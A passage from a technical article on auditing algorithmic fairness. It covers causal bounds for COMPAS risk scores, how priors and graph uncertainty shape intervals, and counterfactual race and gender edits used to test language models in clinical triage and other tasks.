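The interval for the spurious part looks precise for a related reason. With the other two parts fixed at zero, the spurious part must equal the observed gap, which is identified. Its interval is 4.2 points wide. By the present author's calculation, sampling error would give a width of about 4.6 points if the analysis used the 6,172 defendants in ProPublica's main sample. The method therefore recovers the gap in the records and attributes all of it to hidden common causes. Rho and colleagues still regard the spurious part as unfair, since a risk tool could infer something like a defendant's neighbourhood and use it against Black defendants.

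Even the sign of the direct effect of age is unclear. The interval in the table suggests that being older lowers the chance of a high score. Another interval in the paper, from −0.235 to 0.001, just includes zero, and one for all defendants runs from −0.004 to 0.098. These versions of the effect average over different people and hold the mediators at different values, so they need not agree, but an auditor who reported only one could mislead readers.

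Some of the intervals' width probably comes from the sampling algorithm. The overall gap for age can be calculated directly from the records, and with several thousand defendants its interval should be about 5 points wide, but the paper's interval is 20 points wide. Rho and colleagues recommend checking sampled probabilities against observed ones for this reason, and in their checks the fit was worst for sex.

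### Three intervals centred on zero

In an invented example, three auditors each report an effect of zero, with a 95% interval centered on zero, and each has a tolerance of 0.05.

| Reported interval | Range allowed by the data and causal assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 to 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.02 | Within the tolerance |
| −0.30 to 0.30 | −0.30 to 0.30 | Undetermined |
| −0.04 to 0.04 | −0.30 to 0.30 | Undetermined |

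The narrow interval in the top row supports a claim of fairness if the causal assumptions are right. The wide interval below it is compatible with a large disadvantage, a large advantage or no effect.

The auditor in the bottom row has the same evidence as the one above but used a Bayesian method. The prior, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data, was a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. The data rule out effects beyond 0.30 in either direction but do not favour any value in between, so the interval is narrow only because the auditor initially believed the effect was small.

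A prior can unintentionally make a small average effect seem likely. Suppose a model has K hidden types, of which a quarter gain from a change of attribute, a quarter lose and the rest are unaffected. If the prior treats all possible sets of type probabilities as equally likely, the average effect has a prior standard deviation of √(0.5/(K + 1)), which is 0.32 with 4 types and 0.09 with 64. It shrinks because gains and losses tend to balance across many types. Rho and colleagues add only a small constant to each count, which works against this tendency, but their 95% intervals still depend on the prior.

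They interpret a 95% interval as covering 95% of the causal models that could have generated the data. But there is no neutral way to count such models, and the excluded 5% also fit the data. It is safer to also report the lowest and highest sampled values, which they suggest for approximating the worst case. The auditor can also repeat the analysis on the same data with a different prior. If the interval changes substantially, its width is not evidence about the model.

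### What more data can change

The constructed example of job applicants shows which part of an interval shrinks with more data. In both groups, 30% made the shortlist. The table gives approximate 95% ranges for the average effect of the attribute, which is identified, and for the share of applicants whose result would change, which is not identified.

| Applicants per group | Average effect, in percentage points | Share whose result would change |
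|---|---|---|
| 100 | −13 to 13 | 0% to 73% |
| 10,000 | −1.3 to 1.3 | 0% to 61% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0% to 60% |

More applicants settle the average effect, but the other range never becomes narrower than the 0% to 60% that perfectly known shortlisting rates allow.

Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, found the same pattern when testing sampling methods on simulated systems with two variables. The average width of the intervals from Zhang and colleagues' approach fell from 0.92 with 10 observations to 0.71 with 100 and 0.63 with 400. The paper's exact bounds imply that it would approach 0.50 with unlimited data. Most of the width at 400 observations would therefore remain without an added assumption or a different kind of data, such as an experiment. Bellot and Dhir also proved that, as the data grow, their own method converges to the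 prior restricted to the causal models that fit the data. Its full range then matches the true bounds, but the prior still determines which values within them look likely.

### When the causal diagram is uncertain

Rho and colleagues used a single diagram for each attribute, although their algorithm can pool results from several, weighting each equally. They expect the intervals to widen as the number of diagrams grows. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the choice of diagram matters.

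The researchers resample the data many times, run a search algorithm on each sample, and collect every causal diagram consistent with the algorithm's output. For each diagram, they fit a causal model, change everyone's protected attribute, and count the predictions that switch. The positive switch rate is the share of negative predictions that become positive, and the negative switch rate is the share of positive predictions that become negative. They measure disagreement among the diagrams with a score that is 0 if each possible arrow appears in all of the diagrams or in none, and 1 if each appears in half of them.

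In a simulation, the attribute A affected X₁, the first of two features, and the classifiers used only the features. The table shows the positive switch rate of one classifier under different assumptions about the diagram.

| Assumption | Average positive switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0 to 0.68 |
| A comes before both features | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| A does not directly affect X₁ | 0.003 | 0 to 0.05 |

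The false assumption in the last row produced the lowest estimate and the narrowest interval. A reader who saw only that row would have good statistical grounds to conclude, wrongly, that the classifier is fair.

The average of 0.21 in the top row is not a realistic estimate either. Judging by the numbers of diagrams, most samples produced a chain, A – X₁ – X₂. Three combinations of link directions in this chain imply the same independences in the data, and A is a cause in only one of them. The average therefore mixes a switch rate of about 0.6 with many zeros, and it would change if the method weighted the diagrams differently.

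Valério and colleagues next trained three classifiers on the Broward County data to predict reoffending, without race as an input. They assumed that race, age and sex come before the other features and do not affect one another, which left 352 causal diagrams.

| Classifier | White defendants newly predicted to reoffend if Black | Black defendants no longer predicted to reoffend if white |
|---|---|---|
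| Random forest | 42% | 37% |
| Gradient boosting | 29% | 28% |
| Logistic regression | 27% | 39% |

The widest of the six intervals was less than 5 points across, so the remaining differences between diagrams hardly affected the results.

Changing race had no effect in Rho and colleagues' diagram but switched between 27% and 42% of the relevant predictions in Valério and colleagues' study. The studies are not directly comparable, because one audits COMPAS scores and the other audits newly trained classifiers. They also make opposite assumptions about hidden common causes. Rho and colleagues attribute the association between race and criminal records to such causes, while Valério and colleagues assume there are none, so the association has to come from an effect of race. The data alone may not distinguish the two explanations, and the narrow intervals in both studies do not account for this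 disagreement.

The switch rates also don't include uncertainty about individuals, because Valério and colleagues used linear models to give each person a single counterfactual per diagram and so isolate the uncertainty about the diagram. On the Adult data, adding similar assumptions about the order of the variables changed their conclusion from no clear discrimination, with high uncertainty, to confident evidence of unfairness against women.

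### Bounds for partly known diagrams

Su, Tan and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (2026), combine uncertainty about the diagram with uncertainty about the individual. They start with a partly directed diagram, which has plain lines wherever the data do not determine an arrow's direction. Their method sorts the other variables by whether the protected attribute definitely affects them, definitely does not, or might. The counterfactual is identified if a person's profile contains only variables that the attribute definitely does not affect. Otherwise the method tries every possible set of affected variables and keeps the most extreme predictions. It examines only the part of the diagram around the attribute, so it need not list every complete diagram.

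They tested the bounds on a simulated system with 20 variables:

| Profile | Bounds on the effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.173 to 0.446 | 0.186 |
| 2 | −0.098 to 0.188 | −0.055 |
| 3 | −0.023 to 0.232 | 0.211 |
| 4 | −0.102 to 0.197 | 0.146 |

Three of the four intervals contain zero, but every true effect exceeds 0.05 in absolute value. An auditor who took an interval containing zero to mean no effect would have been wrong in all three cases.

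Su and colleagues also used the bounds to adjust a model's predictions so that the worst-case effect stays near or below 0.05. In predictions of reoffending from the COMPAS data, measured unfairness by race fell from 0.232 to 0.048, and accuracy fell from 68.3% to 65.2%. The true causal diagram for these data is unknown, so they measured unfairness under a diagram picked at random from those the search allowed. The result shows that the adjustment works if the true diagram is among them, which it would not be if an important cause were unmeasured.

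### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

The data and assumptions place part of the age gap between −0.26 and 0.32. The midpoint is about 0.03, which looks like a near-zero effect, but they also allow an effect ten times as large. Reporting only the midpoint picks one of these values without giving a reason. A county deciding whether to keep using COMPAS may find a single estimate easier to act on, but it would not contain more information than the interval.

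Some wide intervals support a decision. The bounds of 0.17 to 0.87 on the Adult data are enough to reject the classifier at any tolerance below 0.17. An interval that contains the tolerance can still help the county decide whether to collect more of the same records, which is worthwhile only if sampling error accounts for much of the width.

The objection is stronger against a rule that requires proof that every model is fair. If non-identification alone makes an interval 30 points wide, a model with that interval cannot pass at a tolerance of 5 points, however fair it is. The county would then have to justify further assumptions, restrict the model to features that the attribute does not affect, or test a narrower criterion that can be identified from its data.

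## Changing race or gender in the input to language models and other transformers

A narrower criterion, already suggested for the glaucoma model, is whether the output changes when an auditor edits only the race or gender in the input. Testing this requires no causal diagram. The auditor chooses which copy of a record to label "Black" and which to label "White", so no hidden cause can link the label to the rest of the record. The auditor also sees the model's output for both.

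*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten language models rated the urgency of children's emergency department cases on a five-level scale. The researchers then added one line about the child's race, insurance, housing or other circumstances, without changing the symptoms or vital signs. They compared each case with itself, so differences in how ill the groups were could not affect the comparison. The added line changed 16.0% of one model's ratings before further training on triage cases and 5.3% afterward.

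Changing race or gender in the input tests only for the direct effect, in the sense used for Berkeley. If doctors had recorded a Black patient's symptoms less fully, the original and altered records would contain the same incomplete notes, so the test would miss their effect on the model's output.

### Comparing a gender swap with a paraphrase

Language models often change their answers after trivial changes of wording, which makes it hard to attribute a change to race or gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Compared to What?* using MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They selected 919 questions about diagnosis in which gender was clinically irrelevant and swapped every gendered word. Separately, they had a language model reword one sentence of each original question without changing its meaning, which altered about the same share of the text as the gender swap.

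| Model | Answers changed by gender swap | Answers changed by paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

Changing the patient's gender changed the smaller model's diagnosis in one question in seven, but this was only 0.8 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. That difference is about 7 questions, which chance could easily explain. Without the paraphrases for comparison, the model would seem to base all of the changed diagnoses on gender. The larger model changed fewer answers, but its excess over paraphrasing, 1.4 points, was statistically significant.

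The underlying problem is that an edit never changes gender alone. Replacing "he" with "she" also gives the model different words to process. Yang and colleagues therefore use the paraphrase as a kind of placebo. For each question i they calculate

Δᵢ = d(original, gender-swapped) − d(original, paraphrased),

where d measures how much the model's output changed, and test whether the average Δᵢ is above zero. The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the gender swap. When they reworded 5% of the text in a set of triage cases, a model changed 6% of its answers to one question, and when they reworded 60%, it changed 14%. A heavy paraphrase could therefore hide the effect of a one-word edit.

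The comparison undercut a finding from MedPerturb, a benchmark of patient cases, that a patient's gender and writing style influenced language models more than human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 cases with two Llama models and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed tests or other resources. They edited the cases in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language, or adding colourful language. Using five measures of change gave 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for colourful language on the smaller model. None of the 60 tests of gender edits was significant.

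Swapping gender had a significant effect on the larger model for two of the three questions when the edits were compared with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. That effect exceeded the model's random variation but could not be distinguished from the effect of rewording.

A raw rate of changed answers is hard to interpret without either baseline. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added race and sex to 150 MedQA questions and found that six models changed 20.3% of their answers. The models' answers were partly random, and the added phrase sometimes introduced more than race and sex. It gave a default age of 45, so one question described the same patient as a 45-year-old white man and a 25-year-old woman. Purkayastha and colleagues rightly call their method a stress test rather than a clean causal intervention.

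### Effects no larger than a paraphrase

Two edits can change the same number of answers but have very different consequences. In an invented example, a model recommends treatment for 500 of 1,000 patients described as men.

| Edit | Gain treatment | Lose treatment | Answers changed | Treated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 70 | 70 | 14% | 500 |
| "Man" to "woman" | 0 | 140 | 14% | 360 |

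A test that counts changed answers finds no excess changes, even though 140 patients lose their treatment because of the gender edit. Aljohani and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting shifts towards more urgent care separately from shifts towards less urgent care.

The direction of a change may also matter in Yang and colleagues' analysis of DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people with different demographic profiles. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.73. None of the 14 effects, including this one, differed significantly from the effect of a paraphrase. But the tests compared only the size of the changes, so they could not distinguish a consistent effect of race from paraphrases that moved the log-odds just as far in random directions and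 averaged out to zero.

Samples of 70 or 100 cases are often too small to detect whether changing race or gender affects a model's output more than paraphrasing does, and only an equivalence test could show that any excess is small. Yang and colleagues note that rewording a clinical case may slightly change its meaning, which would make the paraphrase baseline too high. They accept that a null result means they could not distinguish the effect of changing race or gender from that of paraphrasing, and that the effect may still exist.

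A gender effect the same size as the paraphrase effect would still be an effect. The smaller model gave a different answer to about 137 of the 919 MedQA questions after the gender swap. Unless random sampling caused these changes, they violate any rule that a diagnosis must not depend on gender. The paraphrase result suggests that the model is generally unreliable, so making it less sensitive to wording may work better than training it on gender alone.

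### Shifts that leave the answer unchanged

Counts of changed answers also miss changes in a model's confidence. Suppose a model gives "yes, treat this patient" a probability of 0.95, and an edit lowers it to 0.85. The count records no change because "yes" is still the more likely answer, but the probability of a refusal has tripled from 0.05 to 0.15. If the system samples its answers from these probabilities, about ten more patients in every hundred will go without treatment.

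Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) registers the shift. It compares the original probabilities P and the new probabilities Q with their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where the sums run over the possible answers. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. Here it is about 0.02. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, this measure reliably detected moderate effects, while counts of changed answers detected them hardly more often than they gave false alarms. Counts are especially weak when nearly every answer is the same. On one of the MedPerturb questions, the smaller Llama model had said yes in 99 of 100 cases.

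JSD has no sign, so they used regression to find the direction of an effect. They gave two Qwen3 models professional biographies from a dataset called Bias in Bios and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Let Δᵢ be the difference in the log-odds of "professor" between the gender-swapped and paraphrased versions of biography i, and let dᵢ be +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The regression is

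Δᵢ = βdᵢ + εᵢ.

Making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models (the estimate of β). With 4,472 biographies, chance could not explain this. Yet the gender swap changed the answer only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. On a second set of 1,724 biographies, this excess was not statistically significant for the smaller model, although the effect was still clear in the regression.

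The gender bias is real but has little effect on this task, because the models classify most biographies with high confidence. The log-odds have a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 could change the decision only for the rare biography near the boundary, where it would lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.38. A bias of the same size could change many more decisions in a task with more borderline cases.

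### A null result in pain treatment

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, give enough detail for readers to judge their null result. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on patients of four races and two sexes, and compared each version of a case with the one about a White man. They used the same random seed for both versions where the software allowed it, and measured how often each model changed its own answer to an identical prompt. Six of the cases were their own, and 50 came from Q-Pain, a set written by clinicians.

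None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. For pain ratings, there is good evidence of similar treatment, because equivalence tests put every difference within one point on a scale of 0 to 10, and within a quarter of a point for 237 of the 238 Q-Pain comparisons. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because Young and Matthews's initial study of four smaller models could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid.

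The total of 1,386 comparisons makes the evidence look stronger than it is. By my count, 672 of them used only the six home-made cases. The test reverses the signs of the cases' average differences, and six cases allow only 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031, which is too large to remain significant after the correction. These tests, nearly half of the total, would almost certainly have been null even if one of the models had rated every Black patient's pain lower. Young and Matthews acknowledge this limit and rely mainly on the Q-Pain cases.

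A null result for one configuration may not hold for another. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

### Labels, names and dialects

Developers train language models to handle protected attributes carefully, so changing the word "Black" in the input might not affect a model's output even if changing a name does. Young and Matthews therefore tested both labels and names.

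In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four cues to a user's race in 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and the law: an explicit label, a first name, a dialect and a history of earlier conversations. Names and conversation histories produced almost no average difference between Black and white users, but labels and African American English often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, the direction of the difference also depended on the cue.

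The choice of cue affected the models' answers more than the race it signalled. The changes in the answers had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and white users for a given cue, but only 0.66 between different cues for the same race. An auditor who used only names could have reported a near-zero gap for models that responded differently to dialect.

Names also don't work as cues for some attributes, such as age and socioeconomic status, so *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) uses characteristic practices of each group instead.

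The rest of the prompt also affects how many violations a test finds. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, generated prompts from known stereotypes and detected up to 60% more fairness violations than an existing method. In their framework, an answer passes if its fairness score reaches a threshold that the tester chooses, so a report of no violations also depends on that threshold.

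### Changing the features that depend on race

An auditor working with a table of patient or defendant data has to decide which other columns should change when race does. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, tried two approaches with TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. They used the COMPAS defendants' records and a dataset from UTICalc, a tool that estimates young children's risk of a urinary tract infection.

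In the first approach, they flipped race and left every other feature alone. In the second, they asked a small language model to also change any features that race would plausibly affect, while keeping the changes minimal and avoiding stereotypes. They measured unfairness as the average absolute change in the prediction,

score = (1/n) Σ |P(Ŷ = 1 | x′) − P(Ŷ = 1 | x)|,

where x is a person's record and x′ is its counterfactual version.

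Generated pairs were discarded if they contradicted a causal structure estimated from the same data. This left 271 of 398 pairs for UTICalc and 2,853 of 3,696 for COMPAS. The estimation method assumes linear effects and no hidden common causes, so a pair could pass the check and still be wrong.

Anderson and colleagues then tried to lower the score by activation steering. They took the difference between the network's internal activations on the original and counterfactual records, and added a multiple of it to the activations during prediction. They also tested whether a correction learned from one dataset worked on the other. Negative numbers in the table mean less measured unfairness.

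| Counterfactuals | Correction learned from | Change in score, UTICalc | Change in score, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race flipped alone | UTICalc | −0.154 | −0.089 |
| Race flipped alone | COMPAS | −0.125 | +0.165 |
| Other features also altered | UTICalc | −0.021 | −0.018 |
| Other features also altered | COMPAS | −0.088 | −0.046 |

Flipping race alone gave larger reductions in unfairness, except in one setting, where unfairness rose. Anderson and colleagues suggest that records with only race flipped may be unrealistic, so part of the measured effect is a response to strange inputs. The comparison cannot confirm this because the two sets of pairs also differ in size and filtering.

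Steering mainly reduced what the paper calls the direct effect. The indirect effect stayed the same or rose slightly in several settings, which the paper interprets as bias that passes through features correlated with race. Its formulas do not support that interpretation, because they define the indirect effect as whatever passes through one chosen layer of the network. When only race is flipped, no other feature changes, so an indirect effect cannot come from a defendant's prior offences. Measuring the effect through prior offences, as in the Berkeley decomposition, would take a separate calculation.

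The unfairness score depends on which counterfactuals are used. Suppose a model predicts a probability of reoffending of 0.20 plus 0.05 for each prior offence, regardless of race. Changing only race in the input gives a score of exactly 0. If a generator also removes two prior offences from the records of 30 out of 100 Black defendants, to allow for heavier policing, those 30 predictions fall by 0.10. The score, averaged over all 100 defendants, is then 0.03. If a validity check discards those 30 pairs, the score returns to 0.

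A score of zero shows only that the model's predictions did not change for the tested pairs, and whoever generated and filtered those pairs decided what race can affect. The two COMPAS audits with different causal diagrams also disagreed about what race can affect. Telling a generator to keep its changes minimal pushes the score towards zero for any model that relies on features correlated with race, even though the model itself is the same.

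### Teams of clinical models

Developers also combine language models into teams that discuss a case before reaching a decision. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, used such teams to triage 120 real emergency cases on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Each team had five agents running the same model. The agents answered independently and read some of each other's answers in two rounds of discussion, and then another call to the model combined their answers into one decision. The study tested five models with four patterns of who read whose answers. Each of the 20 combinations triaged versions of every case that were identical except for a word such as "Black" or "White".

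In the 60 cases with a reference triage level, the average error for the Black and White versions differed by less than 0.05 of a level in every combination. But all 20 combinations gave the Black versions more urgent care on average, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to moving one patient in 20 by a full level.

Two invented patients show how equal accuracy can hide this.

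| | Correct level | White version | Black version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Patient 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The team makes one error of one level for each race, but it treats both patients as more urgent when they are Black.

In one of the real cases, a 47-year-old man had a fever after a recent procedure and a history of sudden cardiac arrest. All five agents chose level 3 when the patient was White. When he was Black, three agents chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but the two switched to level 2 after one round of discussion. Someone who read only one version would see a unanimous and defensible decision.

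Wang and colleagues used no paraphrase baseline and reported no significance tests, but "Black" and "White" are edits of the same length, and general sensitivity to wording should not consistently favour one of them. With Llama, the decisions differed in 70 of 1,440 pairs, and the Black version got the more urgent level in all 70. The pairs are not independent, because they reuse the same 120 cases, but noise is unlikely to explain such a one-sided result. The evidence that discussion widens the gap is weaker, since the gap grew in 12 combinations, shrank in 7 and stayed the same in 1.

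Removing race from the text at the final step changed the gap by at most about 0.02, in no consistent direction, because the agents' triage levels already reflected race. Telling the model at that step to ignore demographics worked no better. The agents' explanations did not reveal the disparity. In a rerun with two of the models, 62 of 720 pairs of decisions differed, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind them mentioned race.

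A disparity can also appear during the discussion and disappear before the final decision. In a separate test of sex with one model, recommendations for medical imaging shifted in ten cases after the first round of discussion, each time towards more imaging for men, but the final decisions showed no sex disparity. Wang and colleagues consider this a hidden bias that output audits miss, but it would affect patients only if it changed the team's decision.

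Their proposed remedy gives each agent a different version of the patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or no stated race. The team of agents reads the same five texts whatever the patient's race, so the gap in its final decisions is zero by construction. They therefore measured the remaining gap between the agents that read the Black and White versions, which fell by 67% to 94% when every agent could read all the others' answers. This guarantee of a zero gap in final decisions covers only the race label, because any other signs of race in a patient's notes would appear in all five texts.
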